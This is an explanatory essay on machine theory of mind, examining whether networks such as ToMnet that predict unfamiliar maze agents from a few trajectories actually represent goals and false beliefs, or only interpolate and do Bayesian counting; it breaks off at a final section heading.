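# Predicting Unfamiliar Agents as a Test of Whether a Model Represents Minds

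## What counts as a new agent, and why would predicting one show anything about minds?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use these to explain and predict their actions. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have applied it to adults, children and apes. In machine learning, it also refers to a task in which a model receives a few recordings of an agent it has never encountered and predicts what the agent will do next. Some models do this well, but researchers disagree about whether their success shows that they represent the agent's goals and beliefs. Much of the disagreement is about how unfamiliar the agent was to the model.

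Suppose two recordings show an agent, a small shape in a maze, entering a room with a ball on the left and a box on the right. Both times it fetches the ball. The observer, the model that watches the agent and predicts its behavior, must now predict where it will go in a new room, where the ball is on the right and the box is on the left. The agent may want the ball, in which case it will go right, or it may have a habit of going left, in which case it will end up at the box. The two recordings fit both explanations equally well.

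*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) bases one of its tests on this ambiguity, using eight recordings instead of two. The test is adapted from a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, in which infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the hand to reach for the ball in its new position.

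### Prediction and attribution

Behavior prediction is the forecasting of actions, whatever the observer represents internally. Mental-state attribution further requires the observer to represent the agent's goal and beliefs as separate variables that jointly explain what the agent does. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who choose among 24 places in six categories, such as food. A pedestrian first draws a category according to its own preferences, then picks a place in that category from those it believes to be open. If it wrongly believes that its usual food place is closed, it walks to another one, although it still wants the same thing. An observer that represents goals and beliefs separately can work out what the pedestrian would do under a different belief, but one that only correlates past visits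 with future visits cannot, because it has no belief variable to change.

Both observers might forecast the next visit equally well, so accuracy alone does not settle which of them we have. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe people as going from an observed action A to a mental state M by some computation f, and a model as going from the same action to M′ by some computation f′. Even if M equals M′, f and f′ may still differ, just as a lookup table can return the right products without multiplying anything. They also imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. Without recognizing anything, the robot passes the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child or an animal recognizes its own reflection.

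Hu and colleagues compare models with people, but mental-state attribution as defined above is a weaker requirement. The observer must represent goal and belief as separate variables, but it need not compute with them as people do. In another respect, predicting agents is even less revealing than the tests they discuss, because the observer's output is usually an action rather than a mental state.

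Some predictors work without variables for mental states. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a system called ROTE describes an agent's behavior as a script, such as "patrol counterclockwise". After watching a scripted agent for 20 time steps, ROTE predicted the same agent's behavior in a different environment. It was less accurate there than in the original environment, but more accurate than inverse planning, which infers the goals and beliefs that would make the observed actions sensible. The agents in that test followed scripts, so the comparison favored ROTE. Still, it shows that a predictor can carry over to a new setting without representing what the agent believes. Recordings of real behavior have no labels for beliefs or desires, and without labels researchers cannot tell a model that infers mental states from one that has learned a behavioral correlate of them. Doering and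 colleagues therefore work in simulation, where they know the true mental states because they set them.

### Agents that can be wrong

Psychologists test whether someone attributes beliefs to others by using cases in which the belief is false. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) recounts the classic Sally-Anne task. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look when she returns. Someone who answers "in the basket" is predicting from Sally's belief. If Anne had left the marble alone, the test would be useless, because an observer who ignored Sally's mind and tracked only the marble would give the same answer.

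An artificial agent can be wrong about its surroundings in this way only if it cannot see all of them, a condition that computer scientists call partial observability. For example, the agent might see only the five-by-five block of cells around it. If an object outside that block moves, the agent keeps acting on the old layout until it gets close enough to see the change.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, describe such agents formally. An environment consists of its possible states, the available actions, and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. Everything else belongs to the agent, which they write as

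Aᵢ = (Ωᵢ, ωᵢ, Rᵢ, γᵢ, πᵢ).

Here Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can have, and the function ωᵢ determines which it gets in a given state. The reward function Rᵢ assigns a number to what happens to the agent, and so determines what the agent wants. The discount factor γᵢ sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes. The policy πᵢ gives the probability of each action, given the agent's current observation and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues do not assume that the policy is the best one for the agent's rewards.

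The list includes goals, in Rᵢ, but has no entry for beliefs. An agent's beliefs depend on what it has been able to observe and what it remembers. The formal description leaves them implicit, so an observer that attributes beliefs must infer them from the outside. In these experiments, the observer receives the full state of the maze and the agent's actions, but never the agent's rewards, policy or identity.

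Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their network, ToMnet, by meta-learning, or learning to learn. Each training example is a small learning problem in which the network sees some of one agent's past trajectories and must predict what that agent does next. Over many agents, the network's weights come to encode what the agents have in common, and the network infers what is particular to each agent from its trajectories. When a handful of trajectories is enough, this is called few-shot prediction.

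### Five degrees of novelty

The agents in the training examples come from a distribution called the agent population. This population may contain several agent types, which are classes of agents that produce behavior in a similar way. For example, agents of one type may share what they can see, what they want or how they plan. The meaning of "new agent" depends on how the agent at test relates to the population.

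| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| A new episode of a known agent | Training included this very agent, which wants the ball. Only the room is new. |
| A new individual from the same population | The agent wants the ball and sees two cells in every direction, like many agents in training, but has its own quirks of route. |
| A new value of a known trait | Agents in training saw one, two or four cells in every direction. This one sees three. |
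| A new combination of known traits | Some agents in training wanted the ball, and others wrongly believed the left door to be locked. This one does both. |
| A new kind of trait or planner | Every agent in training took a short route to some object. This one follows the right-hand wall wherever it leads. |

The last three rows have a counterpart in research on agents that must act in unfamiliar environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates them with a simulator in which friction and gravity vary. In training, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a pairing that never occurred in training. The survey calls this "combinatorial interpolation"; for agents with goals and beliefs, the corresponding term here is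 recombination. A test with friction at 0.2 falls outside the training range. The example also shows that a new value of a known trait can be close to the training values or far from them. If an observer has trained on agents with fields of view of two and four cells, it can predict an agent with a field of view of three cells well enough from its resemblance to them, but an agent with a field of view of twenty cells may behave unlike any agent in training.

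It is not always clear which row a published test belongs to. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one version of their observer on 120 agents, with ten networks for each combination of three types and four preferred objects. The ten networks differed only in the random seed used to train them. The observer was then tested on 120 agents from ten new seeds. These were new individuals, but all their types and preferences had appeared in training. The survey describes a similar practice with environments, where the test uses random seeds held out from training, and concludes that this rules out memorization but is otherwise only a weak test of generalization. Doering and colleagues also report results on "new agents", but theirs have newly drawn preferences, so they belong in both the second and third rows.

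Doering and colleagues use two further held-out splits, which are test sets with some stated feature that never occurs in training. One presents known agents with patterns of false belief that were left out of training, and the other presents new agents with those same patterns. What kind of novelty these splits test depends on how one describes a belief. If the whole pattern of 24 open or closed places counts as one belief, the belief itself is new, but if each place counts separately, the pattern may be a new arrangement of familiar parts. Under either description, the splits don't test a familiar preference combined for the first time with a familiar belief. How new an agent is therefore depends on the training population and the list of traits used to describe agents, and a claim about "unseen agents" that specifies neither is hard to evaluate.

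### The criterion and its two readings

Under the criterion examined here, an observer that predicts unfamiliar agents from a few trajectories shows that it represents their goals and beliefs. "Unfamiliar" can mean new individuals from the training population (the weak reading) or agents that have new combinations of traits or are of new kinds (the strong reading). New episodes of a known agent don't count under either reading. New trait values count under the weak reading as long as they are close to familiar ones.

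The problem with the weak reading is that if the population contains a few types, an observer can work out which type it is watching and predict what agents of that type usually do. This is interpolation, prediction from similarity to agents in training, and it does not obviously require a separate representation of anything the agent wants or believes. Gandhi and colleagues make the related criticism that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, which makes it difficult to measure how abstract its knowledge is.

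The case for the strong reading starts from a distinction between a theory of mind and a model of one situation. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model of one student choosing among food trucks is not a theory of mind, just as a circuit diagram is not the theory of electromagnetism. The theory lets a person build such a model for each new situation. Chandra and colleagues propose formalizing the theory as a small programming language with words like "knows", "wants" and "thinks", which combine to describe any number of situations. Someone with such a language can model an agent that wants the ball and wrongly believes the left door is locked without ever having met one, because the desire and the belief are both familiar and combine in the usual way.

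With 24 places, each of which a pedestrian may believe open or closed, there are 2²⁴ possible patterns of belief, about 16.8 million. Doering and colleagues train on eight. An observer that only stored a typical response to each pattern it saw would have none for nearly all the others, while one that had learned how a belief about a single place affects a choice could in principle handle the rest. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) note that human infants' psychological reasoning also develops from limited experience yet generalizes to new agents and situations. Their benchmark *AGENT*, modeled on infant studies, therefore tests models on physical set-ups and whole scenarios that were absent from training.

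According to this argument, having a theory leads to success on new combinations. The criterion depends on the converse, that success on new combinations is evidence of having a theory. This is true only if nothing simpler would succeed as well, and some researchers think that rules about observable behavior would.

The strong reading also combines two demands that should be kept separate. New combinations of goals and beliefs directly test whether the observer represents the two as separate variables. New kinds of planner also test whether the observer's assumptions about how goals and beliefs lead to action still hold. The model of Doering and colleagues has explicit belief and desire variables, but it assumes that agents take nearly the shortest path to their goal, and they acknowledge that strongly irrational routing would break the link between intention and movement. If their observer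 failed to predict an agent that wandered, that would not show that the observer represented no beliefs.

### A formal definition from 2026

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines the subject as the problem of learning a mapping

f : 𝒜 × ℰ → ℳ,

where 𝒜 is the set of all possible agents, ℰ the set of possible environments and ℳ a space of models. Each model m : ℰ → 𝒪 in turn takes an environment and returns "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, its likely next decision or its emotional state. A second version of the definition lets f change over time and applies it to classes of agents, of which a single well-known individual is the smallest. Eight principles accompany the definition. Among other things they require lifelong updating, learning from interaction as well as observation, active search for evidence where a case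 is ambiguous, and an explicit treatment of uncertainty.

Since 𝒜 contains all possible agents, the definition formally covers all five degrees of novelty, including planners unlike anything the observer has met. But it specifies only the form of the answer, so a function that returned the same model for every agent would satisfy it. Neither the definition nor the principles set a standard of accuracy for agents outside the observer's experience. Cuzzolin's second principle is that the observer should simulate an agent it has never dealt with by using its own thinking, at least where the two are similar enough. For people one barely knows, Cuzzolin allows models of whole classes, or stereotypes. Both methods apply what is familiar to similar cases, which is closer to interpolation than to recombination.

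In practice, the definition requires none of the five degrees and includes no held-out test of new combinations or new kinds. Cuzzolin hopes that a theory of mind will help in rare situations, where observations are scarce, but does not explain how a theory learned from observations could make up for having so few.

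## How did a network learn to predict agents it had never met?

Cuzzolin's definition requires a function from agents to models but doesn't specify how an observer would acquire it. Rabinowitz and colleagues had proposed an answer eight years earlier. In most earlier systems that inferred goals or beliefs from behavior, researchers wrote the model of agents by hand, usually treating agents as planners that are rational apart from some noise. Their network, ToMnet, instead learned from examples both what agents are like and how to draw inferences about them. It was also meant to be fast enough to keep up with an agent that is still acting. Inverse planning can take a lot of computation for each new agent, whereas a trained network only has to pass recordings of the agent's behavior through its layers. Doering and colleagues still treat ToMnet as the standard example of the learning-based approach.

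### Three networks trained as one

ToMnet consists of three neural networks. The character net reads the agent's past episodes. Each episode j is a trajectory τⱼ, a sequence of maze states and actions, which the net f turns into a short vector. The sum of these vectors is the character embedding:

c = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τₙ).

In the experiments with goal-seeking agents, c consists of only two or eight numbers. It is meant to hold whatever stays the same about an agent across episodes, such as its preferred object.

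The mental state net g reads the current episode up to the step before the prediction, together with the character embedding:

m = g(τ₀:ₜ₋₁, c).

This second embedding is much larger, with 32 numbers for every cell of the maze, so it has room for a map of what the agent has come across so far.

The prediction net receives c, m and the current state of the maze, xₜ. Its first output is a probability π̂(a | xₜ, c, m) for each of five actions, which are the four directions and staying put. It also estimates, for each object, the probability that the agent will consume it before the episode ends. Its last output is a successor representation, a map of where the agent will spend its time. For a cell s,

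SR(s) = (1/Z) Σₖ γᵏ I(sₜ₊ₖ = s),

where I is 1 if the agent is in cell s after k steps and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ makes later visits count less, and Z scales the map so that it sums to 1. ToMnet predicts three such maps, with γ at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which cover the near and the more distant future.

During meta-learning, the loss for the action is −log π̂(aₜ | xₜ, c, m), which is small if the observer gave a high probability to the action the agent took. The other outputs have similar losses with equal weight. Training adjusts all three networks together for two million batches of 16 examples to reduce the total loss. After that the weights stay fixed, and whatever the observer learns about a new agent has to go into the embeddings c and m. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the weights a "general theory of mind" and the embeddings an "agent-specific theory of mind". These names,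 like "mental state net", describe what the designers intended. The training rewards any pair of vectors that improves the predictions, whether or not they resemble a character and a state of mind.

### Agents that plan their route

After a first experiment with agents that moved at random, Rabinowitz and colleagues turned to agents with goals. Each agent moved through an 11-by-11 maze with up to four walls and four colored objects, and the episode ended when it consumed an object. Each agent had its own reward for each object, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. The concentration parameter was 0.01, which puts nearly all of the reward on one object, so each agent in effect had one favorite. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.01, and walking into a wall reduced it by 0.05. The agents saw the whole maze and computed the best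 route to their reward. They could not be wrong about where anything was, so the experiment concerns goals and not beliefs.

After one full past episode, ToMnet's predictions for a new maze broadly matched what the agent did. In a harder version, ToMnet received only a single step from each of up to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved with the number of steps, but they were better than chance even with none, because all the agents behaved alike in some situations. For example, they moved out of corners, and they consumed an object if it was the only one within reach, since this ended the episode and avoided further penalties for each step. When ToMnet represented each agent with just two numbers, agents with the same favorite object ended up close together, although ToMnet never received a label for any agent's preference. This happened even when it was trained to predict only the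 next action.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the cost of a step to 0.5 for 20% of the agents, which made them generally go for the nearest object. A short walk to a green object could now mean that the agent liked green or that it was saving steps. After seeing such a walk, ToMnet predicted that the agent would generally consume a nearby object in the next maze. After seeing an agent take a long way round to an orange object, it predicted that the agent would choose orange from every starting point. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that children reason about costs and rewards in a similar way. But the population contained only a few recognizable kinds of agent, with four favorites and two step costs, and all of them were common in training. ToMnet could have learned what usually follows a short walk or a detour without representing costs or rewards.

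### Agents that learned by trial and error

The next agents were themselves neural networks, trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves its behavior by trial and error. Their mazes contained a fifth object, a subgoal, which they had to reach before consuming their favorite. The agents came in three types, or "species". Blind agents perceived only their own previous action and reward. The second type saw the five-by-five block of cells around them but had no memory, and the third had both this view and a memory. Each type had four possible favorites, and both the 120 training agents and the 120 test agents from new seeds included all three types.

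These numbers overstate the variety. Rabinowitz and colleagues made four agents from each network, one for each favorite, by swapping the color channels in its input. A network that had pursued the blue object then pursued the pink one and otherwise behaved as before. The 120 training agents therefore come from 30 networks, and the 120 test agents from another 30. The researchers chose these 60 by keeping the best 20 of every 33 networks they trained. Blind agents cannot see the objects, so their preferences never show in their behavior, which reduces the twelve combinations of type and favorite to nine that an observer could tell apart.

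The losses show how much each part of ToMnet contributed (lower is better):

| Observer | Next action | Object consumed | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither net, test agents | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Mental state net only, test agents | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character net only, test agents | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both nets, test agents | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both nets, training agents | 0.72 | 0.16 | 2.16 |

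An observer that gave all five actions the same probability would have an action loss of 1.61. The character net accounts for most of the improvement, especially in predicting which object the agent will consume. The prediction net depends on it. When Rabinowitz and colleagues swapped character embeddings between agents, the action loss on test agents rose from 0.73 to 1.69.

The last two rows show that ToMnet predicted the test agents about as well as new episodes of the agents it had trained on, so a new seed made an agent hardly any less familiar. Every pairing of type and favorite occurred in training, so ToMnet could have made these predictions by interpolating, and the result supports only the weak reading of the criterion. The experiment could easily have left one pairing out of training, such as agents without memory that prefer blue. But even that would have tested a new combination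 of a preference with a way of perceiving, rather than of a goal with a belief.

The character embedding offers some evidence about what the observer represents. Rabinowitz and colleagues found little structure in its eight numbers until they added a penalty for the amount of information the embeddings carried. Two dimensions then came to represent the agent's type and two others its favorite object, while the remaining four went unused. The observer even split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls by the right-hand rule and one that used the left-hand rule.

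The network was trained to summarize agents briefly, and these agents differed mainly in type and favorite object, which could explain why it recorded the two separately. The separate place for the favorite object looks like a variable for the agent's goal, but the same method also picked out the wall-following rules, which are habits rather than goals or beliefs.

### A Sally-Anne test with moving objects

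Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether ToMnet would take false beliefs into account by letting the objects move. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, the other four objects had a 10% chance of instantly swapping places. An agent that could not see the swap kept acting on the old layout. It had encountered swaps in its own training, so it corrected its course once it saw the change.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the observer, ToMnet, on 40 agents with a memory and a five-by-five view, then tested it on 40 held-out agents of the same kind. Its input included four past episodes of each agent. The input also showed the whole maze, including every swap, just as the child sees Anne move the marble. ToMnet could output only behavior at this stage and couldn't report a belief, so Rabinowitz and colleagues followed the experiments on infants and apes, in which researchers measure where the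 subject expects someone to go.

In a staged version of the test, an agent saw its favorite blue object and then had to walk away from it to reach the subgoal. If no swap occurred there, its best move was to go back left. The researchers measured how far a swap reduced the probability of this move:

Δ = (π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)) / π(left | no swap).

The probability dropped sharply if the old location of the blue object was at most two cells away, because the agent could see that the object had gone. If the path there was longer, the old location was out of view and the probability stayed the same. ToMnet's predictions showed the same pattern.

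The other version used ordinary mazes. Rabinowitz and colleagues let agents run until they reached the subgoal, kept the episodes in which the agent had already seen its favorite object, and compared what happened with and without a swap. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. ToMnet correctly predicted that distant swaps affect an agent's next action less than nearby ones, and that even an unseen swap changes where the agent goes later. But it did not learn a sharp limit on what agents can see, and to some extent it predicted that they would react to swaps they could not have seen.

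When agents had different fields of view, ToMnet had to infer each agent's field of view from its past episodes. It did this accurately enough to predict that an agent with a three-by-three view would miss swaps that an agent with a nine-by-nine view would notice.

### The observer that had never seen a swap

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained an observer on swap-free episodes of the same agents, then tested it on episodes with swaps. The curves looked essentially the same. They called this their most surprising finding, and it is their best evidence that ToMnet did more than interpolate. Objects never moved in the training episodes, so an agent's memory of where it had seen something never went out of date before the agent got there. The observer had therefore never seen an agent act on an outdated memory before the test.

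This also counts against a later explanation of the result. In *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin describe ToMnet-N, a reworked ToMnet without the module that reads past episodes. They attribute its accurate trajectory predictions in a false-belief test mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. They report no training run without such scenarios, so this may be true of ToMnet-N, but the original ToMnet made much the same predictions when its training data contained none.

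The missing swaps do not rule out a simpler account. An agent with a small field of view does not react to anything beyond it, moved or not. The observer could learn from ordinary episodes that distant cells do not affect the agent's next action, although they may affect where it ends up. It could then correctly predict that the agent will not react immediately to a distant swap but will change course later, without any reference to what the agent believes. To handle different fields of view, the observer would only need to estimate a separate distance for each agent. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) suspect something similar in *Mind the Gap*. They list ToMnet's test among tasks that a network might solve from positions and distances, but add that this is a possible shortcut and that they have not shown any network using it.

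The simpler account also has a difficulty, because the agents in this test could remember objects they no longer saw and walk back to them. For these agents, a distant cell does help to predict the next action if the agent has been near it before. An observer that used the favorite object's location in the current maze would do well throughout training, but after a swap the agent hadn't seen, it would wrongly predict that the agent would go to the new location. The soft limit of visibility might mean that ToMnet partly made this mistake. Where it avoided the mistake, it may have used the object's location from earlier in the episode, which is closer to tracking what the agent remembers.

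The published comparison does not show which account is right, because it measures only how much the observer's prediction changes when a swap occurs. An observer that predicted the agent would return to the old location would show no change after an unseen swap, but neither would one that could not predict where the agent was going. The staged version comes closer to separating the two accounts because it concerns a move toward a particular place, but Rabinowitz and colleagues report results for the observer trained without swaps only in ordinary mazes. They do not say whether that observer predicted, in the staged version, that the agent would return to the old location. They conclude that ToMnet acquired an implicit understanding of false beliefs, and they credit this to watching competent agents with limited views rather than to the network's design.

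### Why predicting beliefs required labels

In a further experiment, ToMnet predicted beliefs explicitly. Rabinowitz and colleagues first gave the agents an extra output that reported, for each object, a probability for each of the 121 cells and for the object's being absent. They then trained the observer to predict these reports from the agent's behavior, with the loss

L = −Σₖ Σₛ bₖ(s) log b̂ₖ(s),

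where bₖ(s) is the probability that the agent reports for object k at location s, and b̂ₖ(s) is the observer's prediction of it. The observer learned that agents with a smaller field of view were more likely to report outdated locations. As with actions, its limit of visibility was soft.

Predicting actions could not have taught the observer to report agents' beliefs, because many beliefs make no difference to what an agent does next. An agent walking toward the blue object takes the same steps whether it is right or wrong about the green one. Even if the observer's embeddings contained the relevant information, training on actions would never teach the network which numbers to output as a belief about the green object. It needed examples of the right answer, which came from inside the agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this would not scale to the real world, where we have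 little access to what others believe and cannot list a belief about every aspect of a situation.

ToMnet's accurate belief predictions also do not show that it attributes mental states, which would require using the predicted belief to work out the action. The agents' belief reports did not influence their actions, because the two were separate outputs of the same memory. ToMnet likewise predicts beliefs and actions through separate final layers, so it can get both right without inferring the action from the belief.

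People do have access to some of their own beliefs, and Rabinowitz and colleagues suggested these as another source of labels. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with an adapted ToMnet in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*. Their observer was also an agent that searched mazes for a target, and its planner kept an explicit probability for each possible target location. The network learned to predict these beliefs from the observer's own movements, then applied what it had learned to other agents. Bianco and colleagues compared it with an otherwise identical network that had no belief output. The task was to identify which of four identical objects an agent was seeking, so chance was 25%.

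With 25 training mazes, the network with the belief output was right in 69.5% of cases and the network without it in 67.6%. The gap was larger when the agent could not yet see its target and was acting on its beliefs alone. In those cases, with 15 training mazes, the two networks were right 58.2% and 51.1% of the time. With many more mazes, the network without the belief output did nearly as well as the other. Bianco and colleagues think that the extra task of learning about beliefs mainly kept the network from overfitting when data were scarce.

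### What the successors changed

ToMnet feeds the character embedding into the prediction net as one more input. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, gave it a stronger role. In their network, Trait-ToM, the embedding determines the weights of two layers of the prediction net:

h = σ(W₁(c) · z + b₁(c)),  output = W₂(c) · h + b₂(c).

Here z combines the current maze with the mental-state embedding, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The observer in effect builds a slightly different predictor for each agent, so it can make different predictions for a cautious agent and a reckless one in the same situation.

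Nguyen and colleagues tested this on agents that had to fetch a key and go to a door of their favorite color. There were 32 kinds of agent, which differed in color, field of view and whether they searched by wandering at random or by guessing where an object was and going to check. During training, the observers received labels for the agents' current intentions, which were to find something, go to it or pick it up. When all 32 kinds were mixed in training, Trait-ToM predicted the intentions of the guessing agents with 82% accuracy, against 76% for a ToMnet of about the same size. In another test, the kinds arrived one after another and never returned. Trait-ToM's accuracy then fell to about 55%, and ToMnet's to 53% or 47%, depending on the order. Trait-ToM's advantage of between three and eight percentage points was smaller than the drop of more than 20 points that both networks showed when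 the kinds arrived one after another.

Both networks also predicted how a swap would alter the agents' later movements. For agents with a three-by-three view, the predicted effect correlated with the true effect at 0.93 for ToMnet and 0.94 for Trait-ToM. Because these observers could encounter swaps in training, this result does not strengthen the argument about the observer that had never seen one. Nguyen and colleagues also used the predictions to guide an assistant that could step in when an agent was about to make a mistake, for instance because its door had moved. The assistant using Trait-ToM succeeded more often than the one using ToMnet and intervened less often.

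Labels for intentions have remained common in this research. In the cooking game Overcooked, the network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) learns to recognize a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, from a fixed list of labels that the game environment supplies. Its vocabulary of mental states therefore comes from its designers. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses all three of ToMnet's networks for agents that work in teams, and trains them to predict a teammate's profile and next action.

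Other changes concern memory. ToMnet compresses an agent's whole past into one vector, so it can lose a single event that matters much later. To address this, *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToMMY, which stores the steps of past episodes separately. ToMMY selects moments of the current episode that resemble the present situation and uses each as a query q. A stored step with key k receives a weight proportional to exp(cos(q, k)/β), where the cosine measures similarity and β controls how strongly the best matches dominate.

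Their false-belief test has three rooms, and the observer sees only the room the agent is in. The agent first sees some keys, then walks through a room of distractions to a box whose color shows which key it needs. The keys may change places while it is on its way back. To predict where the agent will go, the observer has to remember the original positions of the keys and the color of the box. ToMMY predicted the agent's path better than ToMnet, and its weights were high for the moments when the keys and the box had been in view, from which one would infer what the agent believes and wants. The weights show which events the prediction draws on, but ToMMY then merges what it has retrieved into a single vector, so they don't show whether the network represents the belief and the goal separately.

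## Why can a predictor succeed on new agents without representing goals or beliefs?

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on agents without goals or beliefs before testing it on agents with goals. Each of these simpler agents chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, regardless of its position in the maze or its surroundings. One might go left 90% of the time, while another might choose all five actions about equally often. ToMnet learned to predict new agents from a few of their past actions, and its predictions were close to optimal. Since these agents had no goals or beliefs to represent, accurately predicting new agents from a few observations is not enough to show that an observer represents goals or beliefs.

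### Counting the actions of random agents

The agents' action probabilities p₁, …, p₅ came from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, the kind that also supplied the rewards in the later experiments. Its density is proportional to

p₁^(α−1) · p₂^(α−1) · … · p₅^(α−1),

where the concentration parameter α determines how varied an agent's behavior is. With α = 0.01, nearly all of the probability falls on one action, so the agent does almost the same thing every time. With α = 3, most agents mix all five actions. Call these two agent types habitual and erratic.

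Suppose an observer knows α and has seen an agent act N times, taking action i on nᵢ of those occasions. Given the agent's action probabilities, the probability of these observations is proportional to p₁^n₁ · … · p₅^n₅. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the original density. The product is another Dirichlet distribution, with α + nᵢ in place of α for each action. The mean of a Dirichlet distribution is each parameter divided by the sum of all five, so the agent's next action will be i with probability

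P(i) = (α + nᵢ) / (5α + N).

In effect, the observer counts actions, but starts each count at α instead of zero. How much it learns from a single action depends heavily on α:

| What the observer has seen | Probability of the same action next, α = 0.01 | Probability of the same action next, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (any given action) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The action once | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| The action five times out of five | 0.99 | 0.40 |

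ToMnet had to learn all this from examples. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate observer for each type of agent, using 1,000 agents of that type. They showed the observer between zero and ten of an agent's past actions and asked it to predict the agent's first action in a new maze. ToMnet's predictions for new agents closely followed the formula, and its two-number character embedding sorted the agents by the action they had taken most often. The agents had no minds, but in the paper's terminology ToMnet had acquired both a general and an agent-specific theory of mind.

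The formula also shows how an observer should perform on a type of agent it wasn't trained on. After seeing an erratic agent go left once, an observer trained on habitual agents gives a probability of 0.96 to the agent going left again, when the correct probability is 0.25. Its average loss on the next action is about 3.5, compared with about 1.6 for an observer trained on erratic agents. Giving all five actions the same probability would also produce a loss of about 1.6. The opposite mismatch increases the loss less. On a habitual agent, an observer trained on erratic agents has an average loss of about 1.4, compared with 0.2 for one trained on habitual agents. ToMnet also predicted new agents better when they were of the type it had trained on than when they were of the other type.

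When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one observer on both habitual and erratic agents, it learned to infer which type it was watching and adjusted its predictions to match. If both types are equally common, an agent whose second action repeats its first is almost four times as likely to be habitual as erratic, and one whose second action differs is about twenty times as likely to be erratic as habitual. The observer needs only counts of past actions to make these inferences about the individual and its type, even though they sound like judgments of character. Rabinowitz and colleagues write that none of this should surprise anyone. Their point is that reasoning about other agents begins with a problem of statistical inference.

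### Why training leads to Bayesian predictions

A year later, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explained why meta-learning has this result in general. Rabinowitz was one of them. In each round of training, a program draws an agent θ from the population with probability P(θ) and lets it produce some behavior τ. The observer's loss is −log π(τ), where π(τ) is the probability it gave to that behavior. Since nobody tells the observer which agent it is watching, its average loss depends only on how common each behavior is in the population as a whole:

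−Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ),  where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ).

This is smallest when π(τ) equals P(τ). For the next action x after a history h, the best prediction is therefore

π(x | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) P(x | θ, h).

The prediction is an average over the possible agents, each weighted by how likely it is to be the one behind the behavior so far. This is Bayesian inference, but the network doesn't have to sum over the agents, because training pushes it toward any computation that gives the same results. Ortega and colleagues call such inference amortized, because the work done once in training saves work on every later prediction. Their main example is a die of unknown bias, which is effectively a random agent.

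In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 simple tasks for which they could calculate the best solution, one of which involved a three-sided die. The trained networks' behavior was almost indistinguishable from that solution. The researchers could also translate the networks' memory into the counts a Bayesian predictor would keep, but the reverse translation was often less accurate. They suspect that the networks' memory also held irrelevant details, such as the order of heads and tails.

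In this theory, θ can be anything that makes agents differ. The agent in the earlier example twice fetched a ball on its left. Suppose that nine out of ten agents with this record want the ball, and the tenth has a habit of going left. Once the ball and the box have swapped places, the best prediction is that the agent will go right with probability 0.9. An observer that predicts 0.9 has the same loss whether it reasoned about desires or learned how often agents with such a record go right in such a room.

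The theory holds if the network can compute the best predictions and training finds them. *Machine Theory of Mind* could check these conditions only for its random agents. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states the same two conditions. The theory also covers only what the training population makes likely. If an agent type has probability zero in that population, an ideal Bayesian observer will always give it probability zero, whatever the agent does. For situations that never occurred in training, Ortega and colleagues say only that accuracy depends on how well the particular network generalizes.

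### How many agents does an observer need?

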